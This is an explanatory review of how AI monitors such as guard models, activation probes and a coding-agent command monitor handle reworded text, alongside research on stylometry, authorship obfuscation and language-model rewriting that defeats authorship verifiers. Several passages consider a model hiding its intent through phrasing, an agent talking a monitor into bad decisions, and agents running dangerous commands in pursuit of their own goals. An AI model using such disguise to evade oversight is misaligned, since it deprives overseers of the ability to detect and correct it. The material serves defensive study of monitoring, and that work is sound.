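# Separating what a language model intends from how it phrases it, in monitoring

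## Content, style and intent in the text a monitor reads

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often run monitors alongside them. A monitor is any system that reads a model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal state and flags some of them for software to block or a person to review. Operators want a monitor to react to what people and models mean, but the same meaning can be worded in many ways, and the monitor receives just one wording or the traces it leaves inside a model.

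A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands for a user. After running a test suite, it might write "2 of 40 tests failed," "Please note that, of the forty tests in the suite, two resulted in failure," or "Hey! So, two of the forty tests failed." The first version is terse, the second formal and the third chatty, but the user learns the same thing about the code from each.

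Content is what a text says, including its claims, requests and instructions, and what it omits. Style is how the text says it, through word choice, syntax, punctuation, register and tone, with the content held fixed. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an overview of methods that rewrite text in another style, makes much the same distinction and adds that style also includes how a writer organises and links paragraphs.

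Omissions count as content because they affect what a reader can learn from a report. A reader of "Thirty-eight of forty tests passed" cannot tell whether the other two tests failed or never ran, so the sentence is not a fourth style of the same report. Adding "nothing to worry about" would also change the content, because it adds a claim that may be false. Content and style are not always this easy to separate. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of style, and that some of what they call style, such as whether a review is positive or negative, may be impossible to change without changing what the text says.

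Intent is the aim that a text or an action serves, which the text may not state. Philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. Monitoring mostly concerns the last. An agent may delete a folder to free disk space or to destroy a log, and the command is the same in both cases. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines intent as choice with commitment and excludes expected side effects, so an agent that deletes the folder to free space may know that the log will be lost without intending to destroy it.

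Wording and aim can each vary while the other stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Similarly, the test report "two of forty tests failed" can warn a user against releasing the code, reassure a user who feared worse, or support a request for more time. Philosophers call this aspect of an utterance its force, and they treat "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" as having the same content but different forces. A monitor needs the wider notion of content given above, in which a request and a statement differ, because it must distinguish an instruction to cause harm from a report that harm occurred.

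The same aim can also be worded in many ways. On a crowded train, "You're standing on my foot" serves the same purpose as "Please move", although it contains no request. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, uses the term "explicitness" for how directly the wording of a request states its aim, whatever the aim is.

Because wording is a loose guide to intent, some researchers define intent without it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and colleagues say, roughly, that a system intended an outcome if it would behave differently once that outcome was already certain. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) gives an example in which a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 changes its advice on learning that an ambulance is already on its way, it intended the user to make the call. The test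 needs a second run under changed circumstances, and a monitor on live traffic normally has only the first run.

### What monitors read

Many monitors read only the user's request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind at Google DeepMind, which look for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. This is a hard case because such prompts closely resemble the questions that people defending computer systems ask every day.

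Other monitors read the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an answer can look harmless on its own but be harmful given the request that produced it. They replaced two monitors at Anthropic, one for requests and one for answers, with a single monitor that reads the answer together with its request. Testers who tried to break the safeguards then found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query.

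A monitor can also read what an agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that approves or blocks a coding agent's commands before they run. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the bare commands but removes the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. The monitor did worse on a test set of overeager actions when Anthropic left in the agent's messages and the results of its commands. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, leaving only the commands, the monitor missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because the commands alone did not show those requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that experimenters planted in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, while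 the testers themselves caught 13.6%.

A guard model is a language model or text classifier that acts as a monitor and returns a verdict such as safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical family. The developers took general language models of three sizes and trained them further on about 1.19 million labelled examples. The guard receives a written safety policy with the conversation and returns a category of harm and a verdict of "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", the last for cases where reasonable policies differ. The developers paired unsafe requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat a verb like "make" as a sign of danger. When they doubled the share of safe examples in the training data, the guard became more lenient on borderline cases.

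A probe is much smaller. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that developers train on those numbers, using texts that they have labelled harmful or harmless. The simplest probe in Kramár and colleagues' study takes the activations x₁ to xₙ of the n tokens at one middle layer of the model, multiplies each by a learned list of weights w, and averages:

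score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

If the score passes a set level, the monitor raises a flag. Averaging can miss a short harmful passage in a long text, so Kramár and colleagues designed versions that look for the highest-scoring tokens or stretches instead. Probes add almost no computation because they use activations the monitored model has already computed. Their best probes matched a guard built by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini. A probe does not read words directly, but the activations it uses come from a model processing a particular wording, so a change of style could still change the score.

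### Counting a monitor's errors

Most monitors give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Suppose an operator runs a monitor on 10,000 harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that 100 of them score above it. The false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, is then 1%. The operator then runs the monitor on 100 harmful prompts, and 45 score above the threshold. Recall, the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, is 45%. Karne sets thresholds this way, using 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

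At a false positive rate of one per cent, a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would raise 10,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Lowering the false positive rate also lowers recall. Anthropic's monitor for coding agents works in two stages, and the fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which rechecked only the actions the first had flagged, cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. Anthropic measured the false positives on 10,000 real actions but the misses on only 52, so the 17% is a rough figure.

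Researchers often summarise a monitor with a number that involves no threshold at all. AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the harmful item's score and S⁻ is the harmless item's score. A random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

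A monitor can have a high AUROC but low recall, as the operator's 10,000 prompts illustrate. Suppose 45 of the 100 harmful prompts score above every harmless one, and the other 55 score above 8,600 of the harmless prompts and below the remaining 1,400. The AUROC is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.86, or about 0.92, which most readers would consider good. But the threshold allows only 100 harmless prompts above it, and each of those 55 harmful prompts has 1,400 above it, so the monitor misses all 55. To catch them, the operator would have to accept a false positive rate of at least 14%.

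Real monitors can also have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful requests at a strict threshold. On harmful requests in indirect wording, Karne measured an AUROC of 0.92 for one probe, which flagged 45% of the requests at the 1% threshold. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.85 and flagged 40%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a more extreme result for a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out planted instructions it had just read. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out at least once in ten attempts. Gao had set 40 cases in advance as the minimum for a firm conclusion, but catching none is still far below what an operator would expect from the AUROC. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) likewise notes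 that recall at a false positive rate such as 1% can matter more than AUC where monitoring is costly and the stakes are high.

A false-alarm rate also depends on whether researchers count steps or whole tasks. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each step, and it reads ten independent steps of one harmless task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Thresholds also do not always carry over to new data. Two monitors that Gao had set for a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

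### Three questions about wording

None of these measures directly shows whether a monitor responds to content or to style. A monitor could flag half of a set of harmful requests in one wording and half in another, but not the same half, and its recall would not change. To detect this, researchers have to compare the monitor's verdicts on each request before and after rewording. Whether verdicts stay the same after rewording is the most basic of three questions, and the one researchers can test most directly.

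Another question is whether a model could hide an intention through style alone. Its report would have to be accurate and complete, with phrasing that still kept a monitor from noticing the aim behind it. An agent that writes "all tests passed" after two failures doesn't meet this condition, because it has changed the content, and anyone who reruns the tests can expose it.

The remaining question is what defenders gain from separating style from content. Two simple attempts at this are Anthropic's, which removes the agent's prose when the monitor runs, and the Qwen Team's, which trains the monitor on paired examples.

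Much of the evidence on content, style and intent does not come from models with aims of their own. The monitors built by Karne and by Kramár and colleagues judge users' requests, so the intent in question is the user's. Stylometry, which measures writing style, usually to identify a text's author, developed through the study of human authors. To apply results from either field to a model's own intent, researchers would also have to show that the model has an aim of its own and that its phrasing serves that aim. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that outputs and activations are only proxies for intention. According to Anthropic's account of its coding agent, an agent may run a dangerous command because it is too eager to help, because it misjudges what the command affects, because someone planted instructions in a file it read, or because it pursues a goal of its own.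 The monitor blocks the command in all four cases, so the block does not establish which cause was responsible.

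## How writing style identifies authors, and how people disguise it

Writers tend to prefer some wordings over others that mean much the same. Hundreds of these preferences together are often enough to identify a writer, though no single one is. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes an experiment in which eight Dutch students with similar educations each wrote nine pieces on set topics. When software had to choose which of two students had written a piece, it was right more than 80% of the time.

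Stylometry has two standard tasks. In authorship attribution, researchers pick the most likely author of a disputed text from a list of candidates. In authorship verification, they decide whether a single candidate wrote it.

### From a text to an author

Identifying an author by style starts with counting features of the text, such as function words. These are words like "the", "and" and "of", which hold sentences together but mean little on their own. Writers need them whatever the subject, so their frequencies depend less on topic than those of nouns or verbs. Suddaby and Ross (2026), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, trace the use of function words in identifying authors to a 1963 study of the Federalist Papers, essays from the 1780s that urged New Yorkers to adopt the US Constitution. In that study, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted 70 function words to decide whether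 Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve of the essays.

Researchers also count character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, including spaces. The first three-character runs in "the quick brown fox" are "the", "he " and "e q". Runs of two or three characters work best, because longer ones start to reflect the topic. Other measures include punctuation marks and average sentence length. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) used 557 measures, of which 403 are function words and eight concern punctuation. Each text then becomes a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order.

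The second step is to compare vectors. A common method is Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002 and which *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) describes as the standard baseline. It first converts each word's rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the rate differs from the average in a reference collection:

z = (rate in the text − average rate) / standard deviation

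The distance between a disputed text T and an author A is the average gap between their z-scores over n words:

Delta(T, A) = (|z₁(T) − z₁(A)| + … + |zₙ(T) − zₙ(A)|) / n

Here is an invented example with three words. The rates are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Author A | Author B | Disputed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 (+1.0) | 55 (−0.5) | 57 (−0.3) |
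| and | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 35 (+1.0) | 26 (−0.8) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 4 (−1.0) | 6.5 (+1.5) | 4.5 (−0.5) |

The distance to author A is (1.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.67. The distance to author B is (0.2 + 1.8 + 2.0) / 3, or 1.33, so A is the closer match under Delta. Without the z-scores, B would be closer, because the raw rates differ from A's by a total of 14.5 and from B's by only 13. Most of the 14.5 comes from "the", which is so common that its rate varies a lot anyway.

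The example also shows that a disguise might need only small changes. If A wrote the text but used "and" eight more times and "but" two more times per 1,000 words, the distance to A would rise to 1.87, the distance to B would fall to 0.13, and Delta would pick the wrong author. Real methods use hundreds of features, but Brennan and colleagues cite a study in which 14 changes per 1,000 words shifted the attribution of Federalist Papers from Madison, whom most researchers consider the author, to Hamilton. The researchers altered the counts directly and did not have to produce readable essays.

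Instead of measuring distances, researchers can train a classifier, which learns from each candidate's known writing how much weight to give each feature. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* gives the example of a lawsuit in which the games company Machine Zone sued the anonymous author of a critical review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate employers. The company did not use stylometry, so the survey simulates how it could have worked, with 17 other writers and about 6,500 words from each. A classifier that used only function words gave the true author the highest probability, 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. After software translated the text into German and back, the true author ranked third.

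Attribution gets harder as the list of candidates grows. The survey cites accuracies of over 90% with 50 candidates and 25% with 100,000. It also lists conditions that a case should meet: several thousand words of known writing from each candidate, a disputed text of at least several hundred words, and known and disputed writing in similar genres.

A person's measured style varies with genre. When Suddaby and Ross examined the old claim that Percy Shelley, not his wife Mary, wrote *Frankenstein*, they had to drop Percy's essays, which differed so much from his novels that including them made attribution less accurate. *Frankenstein* grouped with Mary's other novels, whether they compared the 300 most frequent words or the 1,500 most frequent three-character runs. In a second analysis, the character runs still ruled out Percy but did not clearly separate Mary's style from that of her father,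 William Godwin.

### People who hide their style

All of these methods assume that authors write as they normally do. Brennan and colleagues tested what happens when authors try to mislead the software, either by hiding their own style (obfuscation) or by copying someone else's (imitation). They recruited 12 volunteers and later 45 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants knew little about stylometry, and most were not professional writers. The paid workers took about an hour on average.

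Each of the 45 workers first supplied about 6,500 words of existing formal writing, such as school essays and reports. They then wrote a 500-word description of their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how. Finally, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their day in the third person, in McCarthy's style.

Brennan and colleagues trained three attributors on the existing writing. The first was a neural network that used nine simple measures, such as sentence length and readability. The second used writers' preferences among synonyms, and the third was a classifier that used the list of 557 measures. They tested each attributor on 1,000 random groups of workers for every group size from 5 to 40.

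On undisguised writing, the best accuracy exceeded 95%, and even the neural network reached 63% in small groups and 25% in large ones. On the obfuscated passages, accuracy fell to about the level of chance (20% among five authors and 2.5% among 40) for every method except the classifier with 557 measures, which stayed above it. Attribution also failed on the imitations. When Brennan and colleagues added McCarthy to the candidates, the methods attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, although the classifier with 557 measures made this mistake only about half as often as the others.

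Machine translation disguised authors much less well. Brennan and colleagues used Google and Bing to translate the 12 volunteers' writing into German or Japanese and back. With Google, the synonym method's accuracy went from 84.5% to 80.5% after German and 84.8% after Japanese. Two attributors that used the nine simple measures fell from about 65% to between 44% and 59%. Translation also damaged the content. A line from *The Road* about things you put into your head came back from German as "the things that you are dead set on always there".

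The fall in accuracy to chance probably overstates the effect of the disguise alone. The attributors were trained on essays and reports, but the disguised passages described neighbourhoods, and a change of genre can by itself lower accuracy, as Percy Shelley's essays show. Brennan and colleagues describe no comparison set of neighbourhood descriptions written without disguise. Deliberate effort surely played some part, since many participants said they had "dumbed down" their prose, and the passages have shorter sentences and simpler words.

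### Recognising and undoing a disguise

If many people disguise their writing in the same way, the disguise becomes recognisable. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes a test on Brennan and colleagues' collection in which a program called JGAAP correctly classified five of six deceptive texts and 22 of 28 honest ones. The sample is tiny, and the program wrongly flagged 21% of the honest texts as deceptive.

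Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, looked for traces left by three automatic obfuscators, programs that alter a text's style. The first simplifies a text by removing remarks in brackets, swapping words for synonyms, and expanding or introducing contractions such as "don't". The second pushes features such as sentence length towards the average of a large collection of texts. The third, Mutant-X, repeatedly replaces words and keeps the replacements that most confuse an attributor.

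Mahmood and colleagues expected edits that disguise an author's style to leave words that don't quite fit their context. They used two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, to estimate how likely each word was given the words around it. In one version of the method, they sorted these probabilities from highest to lowest and plotted them as a curve, which falls faster for obfuscated text. They then trained a classifier to tell the curves apart. They tried 160 combinations of language model, features and classifier, training on some authors and testing on others.

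They scored each detector by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are obfuscated:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best detectors scored 0.92 on academic writing and 0.77 on blog posts. On the texts that had fooled an attributor, they scored 0.95 and 0.83. The four scores average 0.87, but this is a best case, because Mahmood and colleagues picked the strongest of the 160 combinations separately for each set of texts. About half of the combinations averaged 0.72 or less. Two older detectors designed for human disguise scored only 0.49 and 0.24 on the academic texts where the best new one scored 0.92, so a detector for one kind of disguise may be of little use against another.

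Precision also depends on how common obfuscation is. About one in eight blog posts in the test was obfuscated, and the best detector caught 71% of the obfuscated posts with a precision of 85%. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.8%. If only one post in 1,000 were obfuscated, the same detector would raise about 25 false alarms for every obfuscated post it caught.

An investigator trying to identify an author can also train the attributor on obfuscated text. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Girl Has A Name, And It’s ...*, using 80 posts from each of 15 bloggers for training and another 20 from each for testing. Their obfuscators were the simplifying program and a version of Mutant-X. The table shows the percentage of test posts that the attributor assigned to the right blogger. Random guessing would give 6.7%.

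| Training posts | Original test posts | Simplified test posts | Mutant-X test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Simplified | 57.3 | 68.6 | 57.3 |
| Mutant-X | 72.0 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| Simplified and Mutant-X | 68.3 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| All three kinds | 66.3 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

An attributor trained on Mutant-X's output identified who wrote Mutant-X posts almost as well as the original attributor did for undisguised ones. Training on the wrong obfuscator's output was much less reliable. It raised accuracy on Mutant-X posts from 44.3% to 57.3%, but accuracy on simplified posts was 48.5%, slightly worse than with no special training. An attributor trained on undisguised, Mutant-X and simplified posts handles either disguise but is about ten percentage points less accurate on undisguised writing.

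Retraining works when the obfuscator makes predictable changes. In *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) found that retraining defeated their own paraphrasing program and three earlier ones based on neural networks, usually with little loss of accuracy on undisguised text. Retraining failed when their program chose among possible paraphrases at random instead of aiming for a particular style.

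### What a disguise has to achieve

PAN's *Author Masking*, the task description for a series of competitions in text forensics, sets three requirements for an obfuscator. It should be safe, meaning that analysis does not reveal the author; sound, meaning that the new text keeps the content of the old one; and sensible, meaning that the text reads normally and does not attract notice. The last two requirements are needed because a page of random words would be enough to fool an attributor.

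These requirements conflict. A program that changes few words keeps the meaning and the fluency but leaves most of the author's writing habits in place. Each further change makes the author harder to identify, but it may also distort the meaning or insert a word that doesn't fit.

Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, compared seven obfuscators on safety, preservation of meaning and readability. They measured safety with 44 authorship verifiers from earlier competitions, giving more credit for fooling a good verifier than a poor one. The safest obfuscator earned about 43% of the possible points, but a human assessor judged that its texts did not preserve the original meaning. The least safe obfuscator, which applies 20 cautious rules, got the best grade for readability because it changed so little. Potthast and colleagues found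 no program that combined good safety with good text, though the grades are rough because the assessor examined only three texts from each program.

The safest obfuscator in that competition was the simplifying program that Mahmood and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues later tested. It was also the easiest of three programs to notice, as Mahmood and colleagues' detectors made errors on an average of 7% of its texts, compared with 48% for the program that pushes features towards the average and 72% for Mutant-X. Although Mutant-X was the hardest of the three to notice, Zhai and colleagues' attributor recovered nearly all of its accuracy against another version of Mutant-X after retraining.

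A disguise can also look better or worse depending on how researchers measure it. In *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution*, Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues (2022) object to testing an obfuscator against the same attributor that it used to choose its changes. Zhai and colleagues tested Mutant-X this way, and it cut the attributor's accuracy by 32 percentage points. When Altakrori and colleagues tested Mutant-X against a different and stronger attributor, it cut accuracy by between 0.6 and 10 points.

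They also retested translation, using a neural system instead of the older statistical ones Brennan and colleagues had used. Among five writers from Brennan and colleagues' collection, translation lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 84.0%, the largest drop of the four methods they compared. Among five writers of Reuters news stories, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 73.3%.

Whether translation preserved the content depended on the measure. On BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with the original, translation scored 0.31, the lowest of the four methods; the others scored between 0.59 and 0.77. But any rewording lowers the BLEU score, even a perfect paraphrase. Altakrori and colleagues also used software that writes questions about the original and checks whether the new version gives the same answers. Translation scored highest of the four on this measure, at 0.62, compared with 0.68 for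 the original text itself. The second measure is closer to what "same content" means, but Altakrori and colleagues did not check either one against human readers.

These results predate chatbots that can rewrite a page in fluent prose, which have made disguise much easier. Language models have also changed attribution. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a separate copy of GPT-2 on the writing of each of eight authors, then assigning a text to the author whose copy predicts its words best. The method identified all eight authors correctly.

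### From authorship to monitoring

Stylometrists identify an author by style, so a good disguise removes the evidence they rely on. The operator of a monitor wants to know what a text is for, and that evidence remains when someone rewords a request but keeps its content. The fall to chance accuracy in Brennan and colleagues' study therefore does not mean that monitors will fail as badly on reworded text. Rewording puts a monitor at risk to the extent that the monitor has learned a shortcut, a surface feature that happened to go with harmful examples in its training data.

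Detecting a disguise also reveals little about intent. An employee who reports abuses anonymously has a good reason to hide their style, and someone writing in a second language may run a harmless message through translation software. A monitor that treated signs of rewording as signs of harm would flag both.

The testing methods carry over to monitoring more directly. An attributor that was right more than 95% of the time on ordinary writing was close to useless on disguised writing, and tests on ordinary writing could not have revealed this. Developers of monitors likewise need to test on reworded examples. If they also train on reworded examples, the tests should include rewordings from a different source, because Zhai and colleagues' attributor sometimes gained nothing from training on one obfuscator's output when it was tested on another's.

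## Whether rewriting by a language model hides the author

The paid workers in Brennan and colleagues' study took about an hour to disguise their style by hand, while a language model can rewrite a page in seconds. Published results on how well this rewriting conceals the author seem to conflict. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) reports that it defeated an authorship verifier up to 92% of the time when the aim was to hide a writer, and up to 78% when it was to imitate one. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) reports that imitations by OpenAI's GPT-4o failed against six verifiers.

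### Hiding one author and imitating another

Alperin and colleagues attacked BigBird, a neural network that scores how likely two texts are to share an author. They set its threshold at the score where false matches and false rejections were equally common. To hide an author, they took pairs of texts that BigBird had correctly matched and had small open models reword one text in each pair. They measured success as the share of these pairs that BigBird then rejected.

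On passages of fan fiction about 260 words long, success at hiding the author ranged from 6% for PEGASUS, a model built for summarising, to 83% for Mistral-7B with its most effective prompt. On celebrities' tweets, Mistral-7B reached 92%. BigBird's accuracy began to fall only when a model had reworded 50–60% of a text, so light rewording had little effect.

Some of this success may come from lost content. Alperin and colleagues show how each model rewrote a sentence in which a blinding burst of light makes Voldemort and his followers vanish. With the prompt that scored 83%, Mistral-7B wrote only that Harry Potter's fight caused "the enemy's demise", leaving out the light and the followers. DIPPER, a model trained to paraphrase, kept both. Yet the two models scored almost the same across the fan fiction on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, at 76.6 and 77.0. One sentence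 cannot establish how often details were lost, and BERTScore might not reveal such losses.

To test imitation, Alperin and colleagues rewrote stories by hundreds of authors to resemble those of five prolific fan-fiction writers. Mistral-7B, given samples of the target's stories, succeeded on about half of the pairs overall, and on 35% to 75% depending on the target. The 78% figure is a best case for a single target.

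Zeng and Nini tested only imitation. They gave GPT-4o samples of a target's writing and a text by someone else, and asked it to rewrite that text as the target would. The simplest of their four prompts was a single sentence. The most elaborate had GPT-4o draft several plans, write five versions and vote on the best. Three of the verifiers used word or character statistics, and three were neural networks. Zeng and Nini converted each verifier's score into a log-likelihood ratio, a measure that forensic scientists use to express the strength of evidence:

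LLR = log [ Pr(score | same author) / Pr(score | different authors) ]

A positive ratio supports the claim that the target wrote the text, which means the imitation worked. A ratio near zero is inconclusive. Most of the ratios were negative, regardless of the prompt.

| | Alperin and colleagues | Zeng and Nini |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Hide an author, or imitate one | Imitate an author |
| Rewriting model | Small open models, including Mistral-7B | GPT-4o |
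| Verifier | BigBird | Six methods, three of them neural |
| Texts | Fan fiction, celebrities' tweets | Emails, text messages, tweets |
| Success | The verdict on a pair flips | The log-likelihood ratio is positive |

The difference in aim explains much of the conflict. To hide an author, a rewrite only has to move away from that author's habits, in any direction, whereas an imitation has to come close to one particular person's habits. A language model brings its own habits to whatever it rewrites, so a text that reads like GPT-4o can succeed as a disguise and fail as an imitation. The 92% is therefore compatible with the failures against six verifiers.

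Zeng and Nini's measurements support this explanation. GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the target authors' own writing, and verifiers check for the favourite phrases that people reuse. On emails, the rejection rate of LUAR, a neural verifier, was 69% higher for the imitations than for genuine emails by other people. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may partly be detecting machine-written text.

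The aim does not explain why Alperin and colleagues' imitations worked about half the time. The choice of verifier probably matters. In Zeng and Nini's tests, the verifier AdHominem gave inconclusive scores to the same imitations that another, STAR, firmly rejected. BigBird may be easier to fool than STAR, and a test with one verifier cannot show whether an imitation succeeded because it was good or because the verifier was weak. The success criteria also differ. A score that barely crosses BigBird's threshold counts as a full success, whereas a log-likelihood ratio would show that such a result is weak evidence. Neither study ran the other's verifiers, so these explanations are untested. Zeng and Nini also tried only simple prompting, and an attacker who trained a model on the target's writing might do better.

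Newer models did not do much better at imitation from a few samples. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) gave six models three reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, and asked for a new review about a different kind of product. An imitation counted as a success if its distance in style from the samples, measured with LUAR, fell below the threshold that best separates same-author from different-author pairs.

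GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. On average, these five models' reviews were further from the target's writing than two randomly chosen reviewers' writing is from each other.

Gemini 3 Pro was an apparent exception, with a success rate of 32.5%, but much of the match that LUAR measured was copied text rather than imitated style. With the simpler prompt, Gemini's reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, while the reviewers themselves had repeated only 58 sentences between the two halves of their reviews. Gemini still reproduced 690 sentences when a second prompt forbade copying.

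Rewriting also hides some authors much better than others, which average success rates don't show. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) tried to hide the identities of 25 people who wrote reviews and blog posts. They trained a verifier for each author and measured its F1, which combines precision and recall. Rewriting with Meta's LLaMA-3.1 lowered the average F1 from 0.94 to 0.50, and GPT-4 lowered it to 0.63. For one film reviewer, LLaMA-3.1 lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.00, but for another, the score fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. An author who relied on the average could therefore still be easy to identify. Shokri and colleagues did not measure whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and they note that LLaMA-3.1 may have hidden authors better because it changed the content more.

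### Judging ideas apart from prose

The verifiers in these studies compare a text with other writing by the suspected author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) instead gave language models only one text and a short prompt, without web access, tools or a list of candidates. They asked the models whether a person or an AI wrote the text, which company's AI wrote it, or which person wrote it.

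Current models recognise AI text about as well as software built for the purpose. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by an AI in a set of 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

Desai and colleagues also asked for separate verdicts on a text's ideas and its prose. Ideas are what the author decided to say, including claims, events and organisation, and prose is the words that express them. This is close to the distinction between content and style, although some definitions of style include organisation. A person or an AI can supply either part, which gives four combinations. In one collection, for example, people wrote stories in their own words from plots a model had devised.

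The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on a sample of 860 documents. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are Anthropic models, and Gemini 4 Argon is Google's.

| Ideas from | Prose from | Fable 5.2 on prose | Fable 5.2 on ideas | Opus 5.5 on ideas | Argon on ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| AI | Human | 100.0 | 98.0 | 64.0 | 30.0 |
| AI | AI | 96.5 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
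| Human | AI | 81.2 | 99.3 | 95.9 | 98.0 |

The mixed documents best test whether a reader can judge ideas separately from prose. A reader who could not tell them apart would give both the same verdict, so one of the two verdicts on each mixed document would be wrong and accuracy would be 50%. Averaged over both verdicts and both kinds of mixed document, Fable 5.2 scores about 95%, Opus 5.5 84% and Argon 76%. Argon's main weakness is AI ideas in human prose. It attributed 70% of those plots to people, as if it had judged the plots by their wording.

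In explaining one verdict, Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas in a fable about a lantern and a firefly to an AI because the story combined stock elements with a stated moral. It attributed the prose to a person because of ungrammatical slips such as "mistook greatness with size".

The accuracies for AI ideas in human prose are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that this group contains only about 50 documents. The 81.2% figure for AI prose with human ideas partly reflects a strict definition. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, and in the lightest edits from one collection the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words.

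Content may also have influenced some verdicts on prose. Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before language models existed as proof that a text was human. On documents with human ideas in AI prose, its verdicts on the prose were right 35.4% of the time when it cited such a date, compared with 80.3% overall. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four verdicts on either question changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. Opus 5.5 probably used the dates more often to justify its verdicts than to reach them.

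These results are good evidence that a capable reader can judge a text's content separately from its wording. However, they all concern where the ideas came from, while a monitor has to judge what the ideas are for.

### Naming the lab and the person

To test whether models can recognise each other's writing, Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Opus 5.5 for 97.8%. For the other eight companies, the figures were 35.1% and 19.8%. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company instead.

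Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Anthropic has accused the companies behind both of training on Claude's outputs, and a model trained that way could pick up Claude's habits.

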